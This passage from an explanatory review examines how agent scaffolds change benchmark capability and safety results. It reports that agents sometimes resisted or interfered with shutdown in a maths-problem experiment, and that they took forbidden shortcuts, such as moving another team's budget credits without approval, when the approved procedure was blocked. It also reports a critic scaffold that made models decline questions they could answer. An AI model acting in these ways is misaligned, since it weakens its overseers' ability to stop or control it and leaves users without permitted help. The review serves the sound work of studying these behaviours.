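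Other measures compare how the agent worked. One compares how often each type of action occurs, and another counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other. Suppose one run consists of search, read, write and a second consists of read, search, write. The frequencies are identical, but matching the order takes two changes in a sequence of three actions, so sequence consistency is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. A further measure compares cost, time and other resources used.

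Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, running each task five times. They used 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 from τ-bench, after excluding τ-bench airline tasks with known errors. They set the temperature to zero except for reasoning models, where users cannot change it. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. The agents chose similar types of action from run to run, but the order varied much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and the researchers suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

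These results come from one scaffold per benchmark, so another scaffold could give different results, as the paper acknowledges. Using only five runs also inflates the outcome score somewhat. An agent that would succeed half the time in the long run would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five runs can't split evenly and chance often makes the split more uneven than three to two. An earlier version of the paper contained a mistake in the outcome calculation, so the later version is safer to use.

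### Succeeding on every attempt

For many uses, an agent has to work every time. For a single task with success rate p, pass^k is simply p^k if the attempts are independent. For a benchmark with N tasks, it is

pass^k = (1/N) Σ_i p_i^k,

where p_i is the success rate on task i. Two agents with the same average can differ greatly on this measure.

| Agent (hypothetical) | Average success | At least one success in five | Success on all five |
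|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves 80 of 100 tasks, never the other 20 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Solves each of the 100 tasks 80% of the time | 80% | Over 99% | 33% |

The first agent would suit a company that can find out which 80 tasks it handles. The second is better for someone who can check the answers and try again.

Real agents lie between these cases. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems on average in the scaffold used to train it. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% on all five. If every problem had been equally hard, these last two figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. The agent must therefore have solved some problems fairly reliably and had almost no chance on many others, while its results on a sizeable group in between varied from run to run.

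### When an ablation has too few runs

An ablation needs repeated runs of both versions to distinguish the effect of the removed component from ordinary variation. *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (Luo, 2026) shows how hard this can be with limited hardware. The original Agentopia simulates 100 agents living together for ten years. Luo's version had only five agents in an apartment and used a small model, Qwen3-8B, on one consumer graphics card, but a simulated year still took 33 to 40 hours.

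Luo added three components: a memory store that summarises older weeks, four activity periods per day, and scores for physical and mental health. With all three switched on, two runs completed 52 weeks and a third stopped after 50 because the prompt had become too long. Luo did not fix a random seed. One agent, Whitfield, finished the three runs with mental-health scores of 93, 70 and 71 out of 100, so scores could differ by more than 20 points without any change to the set-up.

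The one run without the memory store also completed the year. Its agents' final mental-health scores ranged from 74 to 98, within the range of the three full runs (70 to 100). The run confirmed that the summaries disappear when the component that writes them is off, but it could not show whether the summaries changed how the agents behaved.

Luo compared a ten-week run with four activity periods a day to one with the original single period. In the four-period run, 10% of activity descriptions exactly repeated an earlier one, compared with 58% in the single-period run. This gap is much larger than the three-point range among the full runs, so it may well not be due to chance. But with only one run per version, it isn't possible to tell how much the single-period results vary. The agents with four periods also had more occasions to act, which makes the percentages hard to compare. Luo therefore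 reports the difference but doesn't claim that the extra periods made behaviour more varied.

The health component had the weakest test. Both runs without it ended early, one at week 21 after a slowdown and the other at week 38 after a file-system failure. Even complete runs would not have been enough to show that the component kept the agents healthy, because it also issues the health warnings and decides when an agent dies, so a run without it can't record warnings or deaths.

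## How far do benchmark scores move when only the scaffold changes?

Besides removing single components, researchers can replace the whole scaffold and compare success rates with the same model and tasks. The reported differences for a single model range from zero to more than 35 percentage points. Much of this range comes from differences in how the comparisons were designed.

### Five models in three scaffolds

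Starace (2026) preregistered the comparison in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, publishing his predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data. He used 139 GAIA questions, 53 from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2. The questions require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning, and an automatic grader checks a short final answer. Five models tried every question three times in each of three scaffolds.

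The baseline was an existing ReAct loop. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the model plays three roles. The planner lists the next steps, the actor carries them out with tools, and the rater either accepts the answer or sends it back for another round with a reason. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

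Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. The table counts the rest as failures.

| Model | Level | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 45.9% | 45.9% | 22.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 66.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 83.0% | 76.1% | 70.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1 | 78.6% | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 81.1% | 84.3% | 84.9% |
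| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 22.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 52.3% | 62.0% | 59.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 55.8% | 69.8% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2 | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Starace predicted that at least one model would show a gap of 10 points or more between its best and worst scaffold on Level 1. Haiku's gap was 23 points, so this prediction held.

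He also expected smaller gaps for the frontier models (Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5), because he thought a capable model would need less help. The scaffold's effect differed between models (p < 0.0001), but not as he expected. On Level 2, for example, Gemini's gap was 16.7 points and Sonnet's was 9.7.

His prediction that planner-actor-rater would beat ReAct on Level 2 but not on Level 1 was only partly right. On Level 2, planner-actor-rater clearly beat ReAct with Haiku and Opus, but its leads with the other three models could be due to chance. On Level 1, it had no clear lead with any model.

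The last prediction, that planner-then-executor would do especially well on questions with attached documents, failed. The test was weak because only 16 questions had such attachments. Gemini and GPT-5.5 already solved all the Level 2 document questions with ReAct, so a plan could not improve their scores on those questions.

The gap between the best and worst scaffold also exaggerates small effects, because random error alone spreads the scores apart. If three scaffolds were equally good and each score had an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the expected gap would be about 5 points. GPT-5.5's Level 2 gap was 5.8 points. Starace calls it borderline because its confidence interval excludes zero, but a maximum minus a minimum can never be negative, so this is a poor test of whether the scaffolds differ. None of the three direct comparisons between GPT-5.5's scaffolds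 showed a clear difference.

Starace ran all the models with reasoning switched off, although he had planned to leave it on. The results may not carry over to the same models with reasoning on.

### How a software defect changed the result

Partway through the experiment, Anthropic's service began returning an error code that its Python library could not read. The error occurred when an agent tried to fetch a web page whose address the evaluation software had already trimmed from the context. It spoiled 314 runs, all with Claude models in the planner-actor-rater or planner-then-executor scaffold.

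On Level 2, Opus gave 180 correct answers in 258 runs with planner-actor-rater and lost 43 runs to the defect. With ReAct it gave 144 correct answers in 258 runs and lost none. If the lost runs count as failures, the gap is

180/258 − 144/258 = 14.0 points.

If they are left out, it is

180/215 − 144/258 = 27.9 points.

Starace's headline result of 28 points leaves out the lost runs, which assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the others, 84% of the time. This is probably too optimistic, because the defect affected runs long enough to need trimming, and harder questions tend to produce longer runs. If the lost runs had succeeded only as often as Opus did with ReAct, the gap would be about 23 points. Starace also reports a gap of 13.7 points on the questions that every system finished at least once, but this figure doesn't correct for the defect because it still counts the lost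 runs as failures.

The right figure also depends on the question. Trimming the context is part of the scaffold's job, so anyone using this system at the time would have hit the same failures. But someone who wants to know whether a planner and a rater help Opus would rather exclude those failures.

On Level 1, the exclusion instead shrank Opus's gap from 12.6 points to 2.9, because the defect had mostly lowered Opus's planner-then-executor score. The defect had therefore widened the gap on the easier questions and hidden part of it on the harder ones.

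### Different loops or different tools

Opus's gain can't be attributed to planning and rating alone, because the baseline also had different tools. ReAct, the baseline, had a web browser that the agent had to navigate, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Starace had planned to give all three the same tools, and he acknowledges that comparisons with the baseline measure the combined effect of the loop and the tools.

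The planner-actor-rater and planner-then-executor scaffolds use the same tools and differ only in structure. Excluding the lost runs, Opus scored 83.7% with the first and 82.4% with the second on Level 2, both far above the baseline. These similar scores are consistent with the search tool accounting for most of the improvement, but both scaffolds also begin with a written plan, which could also have helped.

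Structure clearly mattered for two other models. On Level 2, Haiku scored 26 points higher with planner-actor-rater than with planner-then-executor, and Gemini scored 11 points lower. Haiku's Level 1 difference was also above 20 points, so the first prediction still holds even without the baseline.

The baseline's tools may also explain part of its behaviour. On Level 2, the ReAct agents averaged 22.0 tool calls per run, compared with 8.8 for planner-actor-rater and 6.4 for planner-then-executor. A browser operated step by step would need more calls than a search tool, whatever the agent loop.

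### Similar scores, different costs

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found much smaller differences in success. The study ran two models in three open-source coding scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a set of command-line problems, with one attempt per task.

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus solved | MiniMax M2.5 solved | Tokens per solved task (Qwen) | Tokens per solved task (MiniMax) |
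|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |

For a given model, success rates with different scaffolds were 0 to 8 points apart. This doesn't show that the scaffolds were equally good, because the 95% interval for the largest difference, between Goose and OpenCode on MiniMax, runs from 0 to 18 points, which includes the 14 points that Starace measured for Opus. Narrowing that interval to 3 points either side would take roughly 450 tasks, more than the 400 in the whole benchmark. In four of the six cells, the paper's breakdown of failures also lists one or two fewer solved tasks than the success rates imply, a discrepancy of 2 to 4 points.

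Vats and Golev also made the scaffolds more alike than usual by giving all three largely the same system prompt, with the same four sets of working instructions. The scaffolds differed in their tools, what they loaded into the context and how they retried. Scaffolds with their own standard prompts could easily differ more.

They found that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. This figure calls for some caution because each scaffold reported its own usage. The totals for OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK include all input, output and cached tokens, while Goose reports a single number without a breakdown.

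That number looks too low. With Qwen, Goose solved 24 of 50 tasks and took about 18 turns per task, which works out at

28,142 × 24 / 50 / 18 ≈ 750 tokens per turn.

The same calculation gives about 26,000 for OpenCode. 750 tokens is very little for a prompt with instructions, tool definitions and a growing history, so Goose's count may leave out much of the input. Vats and Golev consider the ratio robust because it relies on totals, but the totals are comparable only if they count the same things. OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, which count tokens the same way, differed by a factor of 1.4 on Qwen and 1.8 on MiniMax.

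Token use and cost differed widely in other experiments. Vats and Golev quote results from the Terminal-Bench 2.0 paper in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one scaffold and 57.8% in another, while input tokens differed 65-fold. In Starace's experiment, the estimated cost of a correct Level 2 answer ranged from $0.23 for Gemini with planner-then-executor to $1.20 for Sonnet with planner-actor-rater.

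### Fifteen tasks and one repeat

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, tested the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. They used 15 retail tasks, a temperature of zero and one attempt per task, and changed only the setting that selects the scaffold.

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
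|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Few-shot (with worked examples) | 11 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Act (no written thoughts) | 10 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| ReAct | 8 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

GPT-4o scored 0.667 with tool-calling and 0.400 with ReAct, a difference of four tasks and the largest scaffold effect among the three models. When the researchers repeated Sonnet's tool-calling runs without changing anything, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks. Half the largest scaffold effect could therefore appear with no change of scaffold. None of the models showed a significant difference between its best and worst scaffold.

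ReAct came last for all three models. If the four scaffolds were equally good and the models' results were independent, there would be about a 6% chance of the same scaffold coming last for all three. The models shared the same tasks, which makes such agreement somewhat more likely, so this is at most weak evidence that ReAct is the worst of the four.

A separate problem with the few-shot row is that τ-bench's few-shot agent loaded examples that overlapped with the test tasks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs the same models in several scaffolds, found the overlap and left that scaffold out of its analysis. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues point out that the overlap was in the airline tasks and that they used only retail tasks.

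### How much work the scaffold leaves to the model

A scaffold can handle so much of a task that the choice of model has little effect on the score. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found this in ComtradeBench, their benchmark in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The original scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. On the published leaderboard, Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

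The researchers then made the model responsible for all these steps and compared the two versions on one task. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines precision P (the share of submitted records that are correct) and recall R (the share of the correct records that the agent submitted):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

With the original scaffold, all seven models scored 1.0. When the models had to do the work themselves, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 still scored 1.0, but GPT-4o fell to 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B fell to zero, the bottom of the scale.

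GPT-4o's failures came from a page-numbering mistake. In a set of 30 runs, it always began by requesting page 0 of a list that starts at page 1, and it received an error message that suggested trying again. In 14 runs it tried another page and solved the task, and in the other 16 it repeated the same request until it gave up. A scaffold that fetches the pages itself prevents this mistake.

The weakest models scored zero without the original scaffold, but they may still have been able to do part of the task. Without it, a model also had to write out every record in a single submission. Llama could fetch most of the records with an intermediate version of the scaffold, but it submitted an empty file when it had to do everything itself.

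Scores near the top or bottom of the scale leave little room for a scaffold to matter. If a better scaffold doubles the odds of success, a model that succeeds half the time improves to 67%, a gain of 17 points, but a model that starts at 90% or 5% gains only about 5 points. This could explain some of the small Level 1 gaps in the GAIA experiment. It can't explain why planner-then-executor raised Gemini's Level 2 score by 17 points and GPT-5.5's by only 6, because the two models had fairly similar Level 2 scores with ReAct.

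### One instruction, or a different way of handling context

The size of a scaffold change is also a poor guide to its effect. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, changed a single instruction in an agent built on Codex to encourage it to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A simple script then resumed the conversation with a reminder of the goal but no advice about the task.

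He tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at two levels of reasoning effort each. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the agent has to discover, the new instruction raised the average score by 1.4 to 7.3 points. On a set of mazes, the change ranged from −0.2 to +5.2 points. The instruction had small and inconsistent effects on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench. The models used more tokens on the games with the new instruction, so part of the improvement there may come from extra computation.

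Rodionov also compared this agent with one designed specifically for ARC-AGI-3, which did better. He then had the script restart a game whenever it ended, instead of leaving that decision to the model. The change gave the model no new information, because the description of the games already contained this convention, but it closed roughly 34% to 60% of the difference between the two agents.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the same benchmark, reported a much larger gap in September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, to compare them. The Provider Adapter harness uses context-management features that OpenAI designed. The 37-point difference suggests that scaffolds still matter even for strong models.

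### Averages and individual models

A scaffold that helps one model may hinder another, so averaging over models can hide large effects. The table shows the gap between the best and worst scaffold when scores are averaged over all models, and the largest such gap for any one model. Most of these figures are calculated from the published scores.

| Comparison | Scored runs per model and scaffold | Gap after averaging | Largest gap for one model |
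|---|---|---|---|
| Starace, Level 2, lost runs counted as failures | 258 | 8.4 points | 20.2 points (Haiku) |
| Vats and Golev | 50 | 5.0 points | 8.0 points (MiniMax) |
| Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, τ-bench | 15 | 22.2 points | 26.7 points (GPT-4o) |
| *EvoX* | About 115 | 6.6 points | At least 10.7 points (GLM-5.3) |

The last row comes from *EvoX*, in which Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared six scaffolds using six models and tasks from five benchmarks. They kept the 691 task-model pairs for which every scaffold had a valid result. Overall success ranged from 49.6% for Codex to 56.2% for their own scaffold, EvoX. EvoX led the runner-up, Pi, by about two of the 691 pairs, which is weak evidence that EvoX is better.

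The best scaffold varied by model, so the one with the highest overall average isn't always the best choice. Codex had the lowest average but the highest score with GPT-6 Astra (80.2%), which is from the same company. Claude Code likewise did best with Anthropic's Opus 5 (74.8%). EvoX led with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, beating the average of the other scaffolds by 10.7 and 7.9 points.

On GAIA, the two scaffolds also had similar averages but large, opposite effects on individual models. With lost runs counted as failures, planner-actor-rater averaged 65.5% on Level 2 and planner-then-executor averaged 63.2%. Planner-actor-rater scored 20 points higher than planner-then-executor with Haiku, but 11 points lower with Gemini.

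Studies also disagree about whether the model or the scaffold matters more. According to Rodionov, Exgentic tested five agent designs with five models on six benchmarks and found that the choice of model explained more of the overall variation, although the design still mattered for a given model. *MASEval* (2026) found that model and scaffold had effects of similar size across six domains, with an average range of 14.2 points between models and 12.4 points between scaffolds.

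Which models a study includes can produce this kind of disagreement. *MASEval* compared models of similar capability, which keeps the differences between them small. In Starace's ReAct runs on Level 2, scores spanned 45 points across all five models but 21 across the three frontier models. Adding a weak model to a study makes the choice of model look more important, even if the scaffolds' effects stay the same.

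Model rankings may change less than scores when the scaffold changes. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used data from 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations to test whether a small set of tasks can predict results on a full benchmark. When the scaffold changed, predictions of exact scores got worse, while predictions of rank order remained stable. This evidence is indirect, because the study tested predictions from a subset of tasks rather than whether two scaffolds rank the same models alike.

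The GAIA results suggest that this stability may not extend to the top of a ranking. When the runs lost to the defect are excluded, each scaffold had a different leader on Level 2: GPT-5.5 with ReAct (76.4%), Opus with planner-actor-rater (83.7%) and Gemini with planner-then-executor (86.0%). Some of these leads are small, and the exclusion probably favors Opus. Haiku came last with all three scaffolds on both levels.

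## Does the scaffold change how safe an agent appears?

Safety tests check, for example, whether an agent gives biased answers, refuses harmless requests or breaks a rule to finish its work. A new scaffold can change these scores just as it changes capability scores, but the change is harder to interpret. Suppose an agent makes an unauthorised payment in 10% of its runs, and a new scaffold halves that rate. The scaffold could have changed any of three things:

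- Conduct: the agent has the chance to make the payment as often as before, but takes it half as often.
- Opportunity: the agent has the chance in only half as many runs, perhaps because it runs out of steps first.
- Measurement: the agent makes just as many payments, but the scorer misses half of them.

If the scorer raises no false alarms, the recorded rate is

o × m × d,

where o is the share of runs in which the agent could make the payment, m is the share of those in which it does, and d is the share of payments that the scorer detects. Halving any one of them turns 10% into 5%, so the rate alone can't show which one changed.

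### How a question can lose its options

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, put the same 2,617 questions to six models in four configurations:

- Direct: one call to the model, with no scaffold
- ReAct: a loop of up to five cycles with a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search
- Multi-agent: the model answers, a second call criticises the answer, and the model can revise it once
- Map-reduce: the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call and combines the answers

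The questions came from BBQ (social bias), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), a set on sycophancy (adopting the user's opinion) and a mix of XSTest and OR-Bench (refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones). All except the refusal questions were multiple-choice. Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112. Most of the excluded responses were 2,000 sycophancy answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro that had been mislabelled as Gemini 3 Pro's.

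On average, 75.9% of direct responses were safe, compared with 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% for multi-agent and 68.6% for map-reduce. The 7.3-point drop from direct responses to map-reduce is about one extra failure for every 14 questions.

An invented example shows how map-reduce can produce such a failure. A passage describes a woman and her grandson setting up a new phone, and the question is who found it difficult. The options are the woman, the grandson and "not enough information". The last is correct because the passage doesn't say.

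1. The first call sees the passage, the question and the options. It writes sub-questions, including "Who is more likely to find a new phone difficult?"
2. A worker call sees only that sub-question and some general instructions. It replies that older people often find phones harder.
3. The final call sees the original question and options again, along with the worker's reply, and chooses the woman.

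The scorer correctly marks the answer as biased. But the worker's reply may have been reasonable for the question it received, which was not the test question.

Gringras searched the prompts of 150 map-reduce runs for option labels. The labels appeared in 75 of the 150 prompts to the first call (some questions had no options) but in only 8 of the 423 prompts to workers. For 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, Gringras then added the options back to every worker's prompt, with an instruction to consider them.

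| Model | Map-reduce effect, all benchmarks | Safe answers out of 200: direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −15.5 points | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −15.1 points | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| GPT-5.2 | −6.9 points | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −6.1 points | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.9 points | 158 | 143 | 143 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.8 points | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

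Across the five models, the loss on these questions shrank from 17.3 points to 7.0. Opus recovered nearly all of its loss, Llama recovered none, and GPT-5.2's gain is borderline. A smaller test with DeepSeek on 50 BBQ questions had a similar result: accuracy fell by 28 points with this map-reduce scaffold but by only 4 with a version from the software library LangChain, in which the workers also see the original question.

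When Gringras put 220 questions to five models in both multiple-choice and open-ended formats, the models scored higher on the open-ended versions in all three safety benchmarks: 53.3% against 33.7% for sycophancy, 99.2% against 94.3% for BBQ and 85.0% against 79.3% for TruthfulQA. Some of the gap may come from the grading, because a model graded the open-ended answers while software matched the multiple-choice answers to a key. Still, the results give no sign that answering without options makes a model less safe. Scores more likely fell under map-reduce because the final call has to choose an option using replies that workers wrote without seeing the options, not simply because the questions became open-ended.

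The same experiment included a scaffold that gave three workers the whole question and then combined their answers. With the question format held constant, this scaffold and direct calls got almost the same number of questions right. Both got 772 of 1,100 right on multiple-choice questions, while on open-ended questions the scaffold got 837 right and direct calls got 843.

With the original map-reduce scaffold, DeepSeek's rate of biased answers rose from 2.7% to 28.9% on BBQ questions whose passage leaves the answer open. Anyone using the scaffold would still receive those answers, which is a good reason to avoid using DeepSeek with it. However, the increase is weak evidence that DeepSeek is more biased when it sees the whole question.

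The effect also varied by benchmark. Map-reduce lowered TruthfulQA scores by 19.3 points and BBQ scores by about 8, but it raised scores on the refusal questions by 8.4. Sycophancy hardly changed on average (+0.4 points), although Opus's share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2% and Llama's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%.

### A critic that makes the agent too cautious

The ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds each lowered the average score by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as negligible. For the multi-agent scaffold, this small average change is the result of larger changes that mostly cancel out. TruthfulQA scores rose by 4.1 points and sycophancy scores by 2.1, but accuracy on BBQ questions whose passage states the answer fell from 84.9% to 67.9%.

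Missing options can't explain this drop, so Gringras tested the wording of the review instructions. Three versions of a scaffold made the same four calls but differed in how forcefully they told the model to review its answer. On BBQ, the mildest version changed no model's accuracy by more than 4 points. The most forceful instruction to look for bias lowered accuracy for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. On questions where the passage stated the answer, the share of "unknown" answers rose from 9.4% to 31.6%.

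On TruthfulQA, a forceful instruction to look for misconceptions had the opposite effect, raising every model's score. Gringras concludes that the content of the prompts matters, not the number of calls. The BBQ results support this, but on TruthfulQA even the mildest version raised Llama's score by 10.3 points.

Here the scaffold changed the agent's behavior. The model had the question and the answer options, and it declined to answer more often. Whether this made it less safe is debatable, because BBQ counts "unknown" as a failure when the passage names the person.

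These experiments used short questions, and agents may behave differently on long tasks. The ReAct agent called a tool in only about a quarter of its runs, so its small effect is weak evidence about agents that browse the web or edit files. Each scaffold also came with only one set of prompts, so the main comparison can't separate the effect of the structure from that of the wording. Gringras built much of the test software with the help of Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Leaving Opus out reduces the map-reduce drop to 5.6 points.

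### When the approved route is blocked

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) studies instrumental behaviour in agents, meaning actions that would help with almost any goal, such as resisting shutdown or acquiring resources. Its seven tasks resemble office work, and each has an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, an agent has to fix a budget shortfall and could take credits from another team without approval.

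Ten models ran each task's eight variants three times, for a total of 1,680 runs, all with the same simple ReAct scaffold. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Variant | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| Baseline with monitoring | 6 |
| Vague rules about the shortcut | 14 |
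| Critical stakes | 4 |
| Critical stakes with existential framing | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless for the task | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

Blocking the official procedure had by far the largest effect. Raising the stakes had no visible effect, though with counts this low the true change could be about three points in either direction. Agents took a permitted shortcut much less often when it didn't help with the task, which suggests they took it partly because it was useful. The shortcut was permitted in 18 of the 86 cases, so the headline rate includes some behavior that broke no rules.

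In the seven variants with a working procedure, agents succeeded by following it in 95.7% of valid runs, so most of them never had to choose between breaking a rule and failing. The low baseline rate therefore doesn't show what agents do when they face that choice. Blocking the procedure created the choice, which explains the increase without any change in how the models weigh rules against success.

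Models differed a lot within this one scaffold. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. But the latter two each had only 21 runs with the procedure blocked, and zero cases in 21 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 13%.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also ran a small follow-up with the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most shortcuts. With the procedure blocked, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them to report obstacles instead of breaking policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did stating the policy clearly in the prompt. The third change gave the agents an approved way to report that they were stuck and counted the report as finishing the task. They again took the shortcut in 4 runs, and the other 14 ended with an accepted report. If the runs are independent, a drop from 13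 to 4 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Gemini Pro accounted for most of the improvement, and Flash still took the shortcut in 3 or 4 of its 9 runs under each change.

The scaffold often determines whether an agent can report a problem and stop. The same model may look more willing to break rules in a scaffold without that option than in one with it.

### Changing only the shutdown instructions

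In a well-known 2025 experiment, models worked through a series of maths problems until a message warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models, notably OpenAI's o3, interfered with the shutdown to finish the problems. Researchers later rebuilt the experiment for Gemini 2.5 Pro, varied the instructions, and ran each version 1,000 times.

| What the instructions said about shutdown | Gemini complied immediately |
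|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Allow it if a warning appears | 84% |
| Allowing it takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |

The 7% figure covers only the runs in which Gemini immediately asked for the next problem. The researchers counted anything else as non-compliance, including an attempt to hand in its answers early, so Gemini didn't necessarily sabotage the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. The original experiment had counted only successful sabotage. The clearest instructions also told Gemini to keep asking for problems, because it had sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing.

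With the same clear instructions, o3 and o4-mini never resisted in 500 runs of each version. The original experiment also tested clearer instructions, worded differently, but some resistance remained, so the exact wording matters.

The researchers who rebuilt the experiment argue that conflicting instructions confused the models, because the user had asked them to finish the problems but also to accept a shutdown that would prevent this. Gemini's written reasoning supports this explanation. In 89% of the cases where Gemini failed to comply despite advance warning, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown was part of the puzzle. All three models also complied every time the shutdown came after they had finished the problems, which is hard to explain if they have a general drive to survive.

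Critics reply that this is still the behaviour safety researchers worry about. A model that resists shutdown to finish a task is already reasoning instrumentally, and an explicit enough instruction may outweigh that reasoning without removing it. On this view, the tendency could return in any situation the instructions don't cover.

The two sides agree on most of the facts and disagree mainly about how far the effect of clear instructions will generalise. The experiments show that these models had no drive to survive strong enough to override a clear instruction in this setting, but they can't rule out a weaker one. *Instrumental Choices* suggests that ambiguity doesn't fully explain instrumental behaviour in general, because agents sometimes took shortcuts that the rules clearly forbade. A model-assisted review confirmed 83 of the 86 cases as shortcuts taken for the sake of the task. In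 69 of those, the agent had first opened a document setting out the relevant policy or limits, though it may not have understood it.

### Telling conduct, opportunity and measurement apart

When two scaffolds produce different safety scores, researchers can check the possible explanations in order, starting with the cheapest.

Researchers can first rescore the saved runs from both scaffolds in the same way and read a sample, including runs that the scorer marked as safe. If the difference disappears, it came from the measurement. In Gringras's study, ReAct appeared to lower Gemini's multiple-choice score by 1.6 points, but it raised the score by 0.6 points once Gringras excluded answers that the software couldn't read. *Instrumental Choices* had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Its scorer flagged two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in which the agent had followed the rules, apparently because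 the scorer treated a command that reads a file as an attempt to change one.

If a difference remains, the next step is to count how often each agent reached a point where it could misbehave and had a reason to. Suppose one agent gets stuck in 80 of 100 runs and takes a forbidden shortcut in 20 of those, while the other gets stuck in 20 of 100 and takes it in 5 of those. The overall rates are 20% and 5%, but both agents take the shortcut in a quarter of the runs where they get stuck. This would suggest that the agents differed in how often they had an opportunity to misbehave, although the runs where they got stuck might not have been equally difficult.

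To test directly whether a scaffold changes conduct, researchers can start two agents that differ only in scaffold from the same point, with the same history, information and available actions. If one still misbehaves more often under the same scoring, the scaffold is the cause.

Map-reduce shows that a real case may not fit into one category. Opus's multiple-choice score fell by 14.7 points, or by 10.7 when unreadable answers were excluded, so part of the drop was a measurement problem. The missing options are harder to classify, because the scorer judged the final answers correctly but the workers couldn't choose the safe option. With the options restored, Opus's loss on the 200 test questions shrank from 16 points to 1.5, which leaves little evidence that its conduct changed. GPT-5.2 still lost 9 points, either because splitting up the question changed its conduct or because its workers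 lacked something else, such as part of the passage.

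## How can an experiment separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's?

Researchers first have to decide what they want to claim. Suppose three models run in three scaffolds, with enough tasks and repeats that chance doesn't affect the results. The success rates below are invented.

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Scaffold 3 | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62% | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
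| Model B | 70% | 40% | 52% | 54% | 70% |
| Model C | 58% | 66% | 50% | 58% | 66% |

Model C is the best choice for a company whose product already uses scaffold 2. Model A is the safest choice for someone who doesn't yet know which scaffold they will use. For someone who wants to know the most that any of these models can do, the relevant result is the 70% that model B reaches in its best scaffold.

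All three conclusions are correct, but each needs a different experiment. To learn about a deployed system, researchers can run it repeatedly without changing the scaffold. To compare models across scaffolds, they have to run every model in several scaffolds. To find the most a model can do, they have to search for a scaffold that suits it.

### One standard scaffold or one for each model

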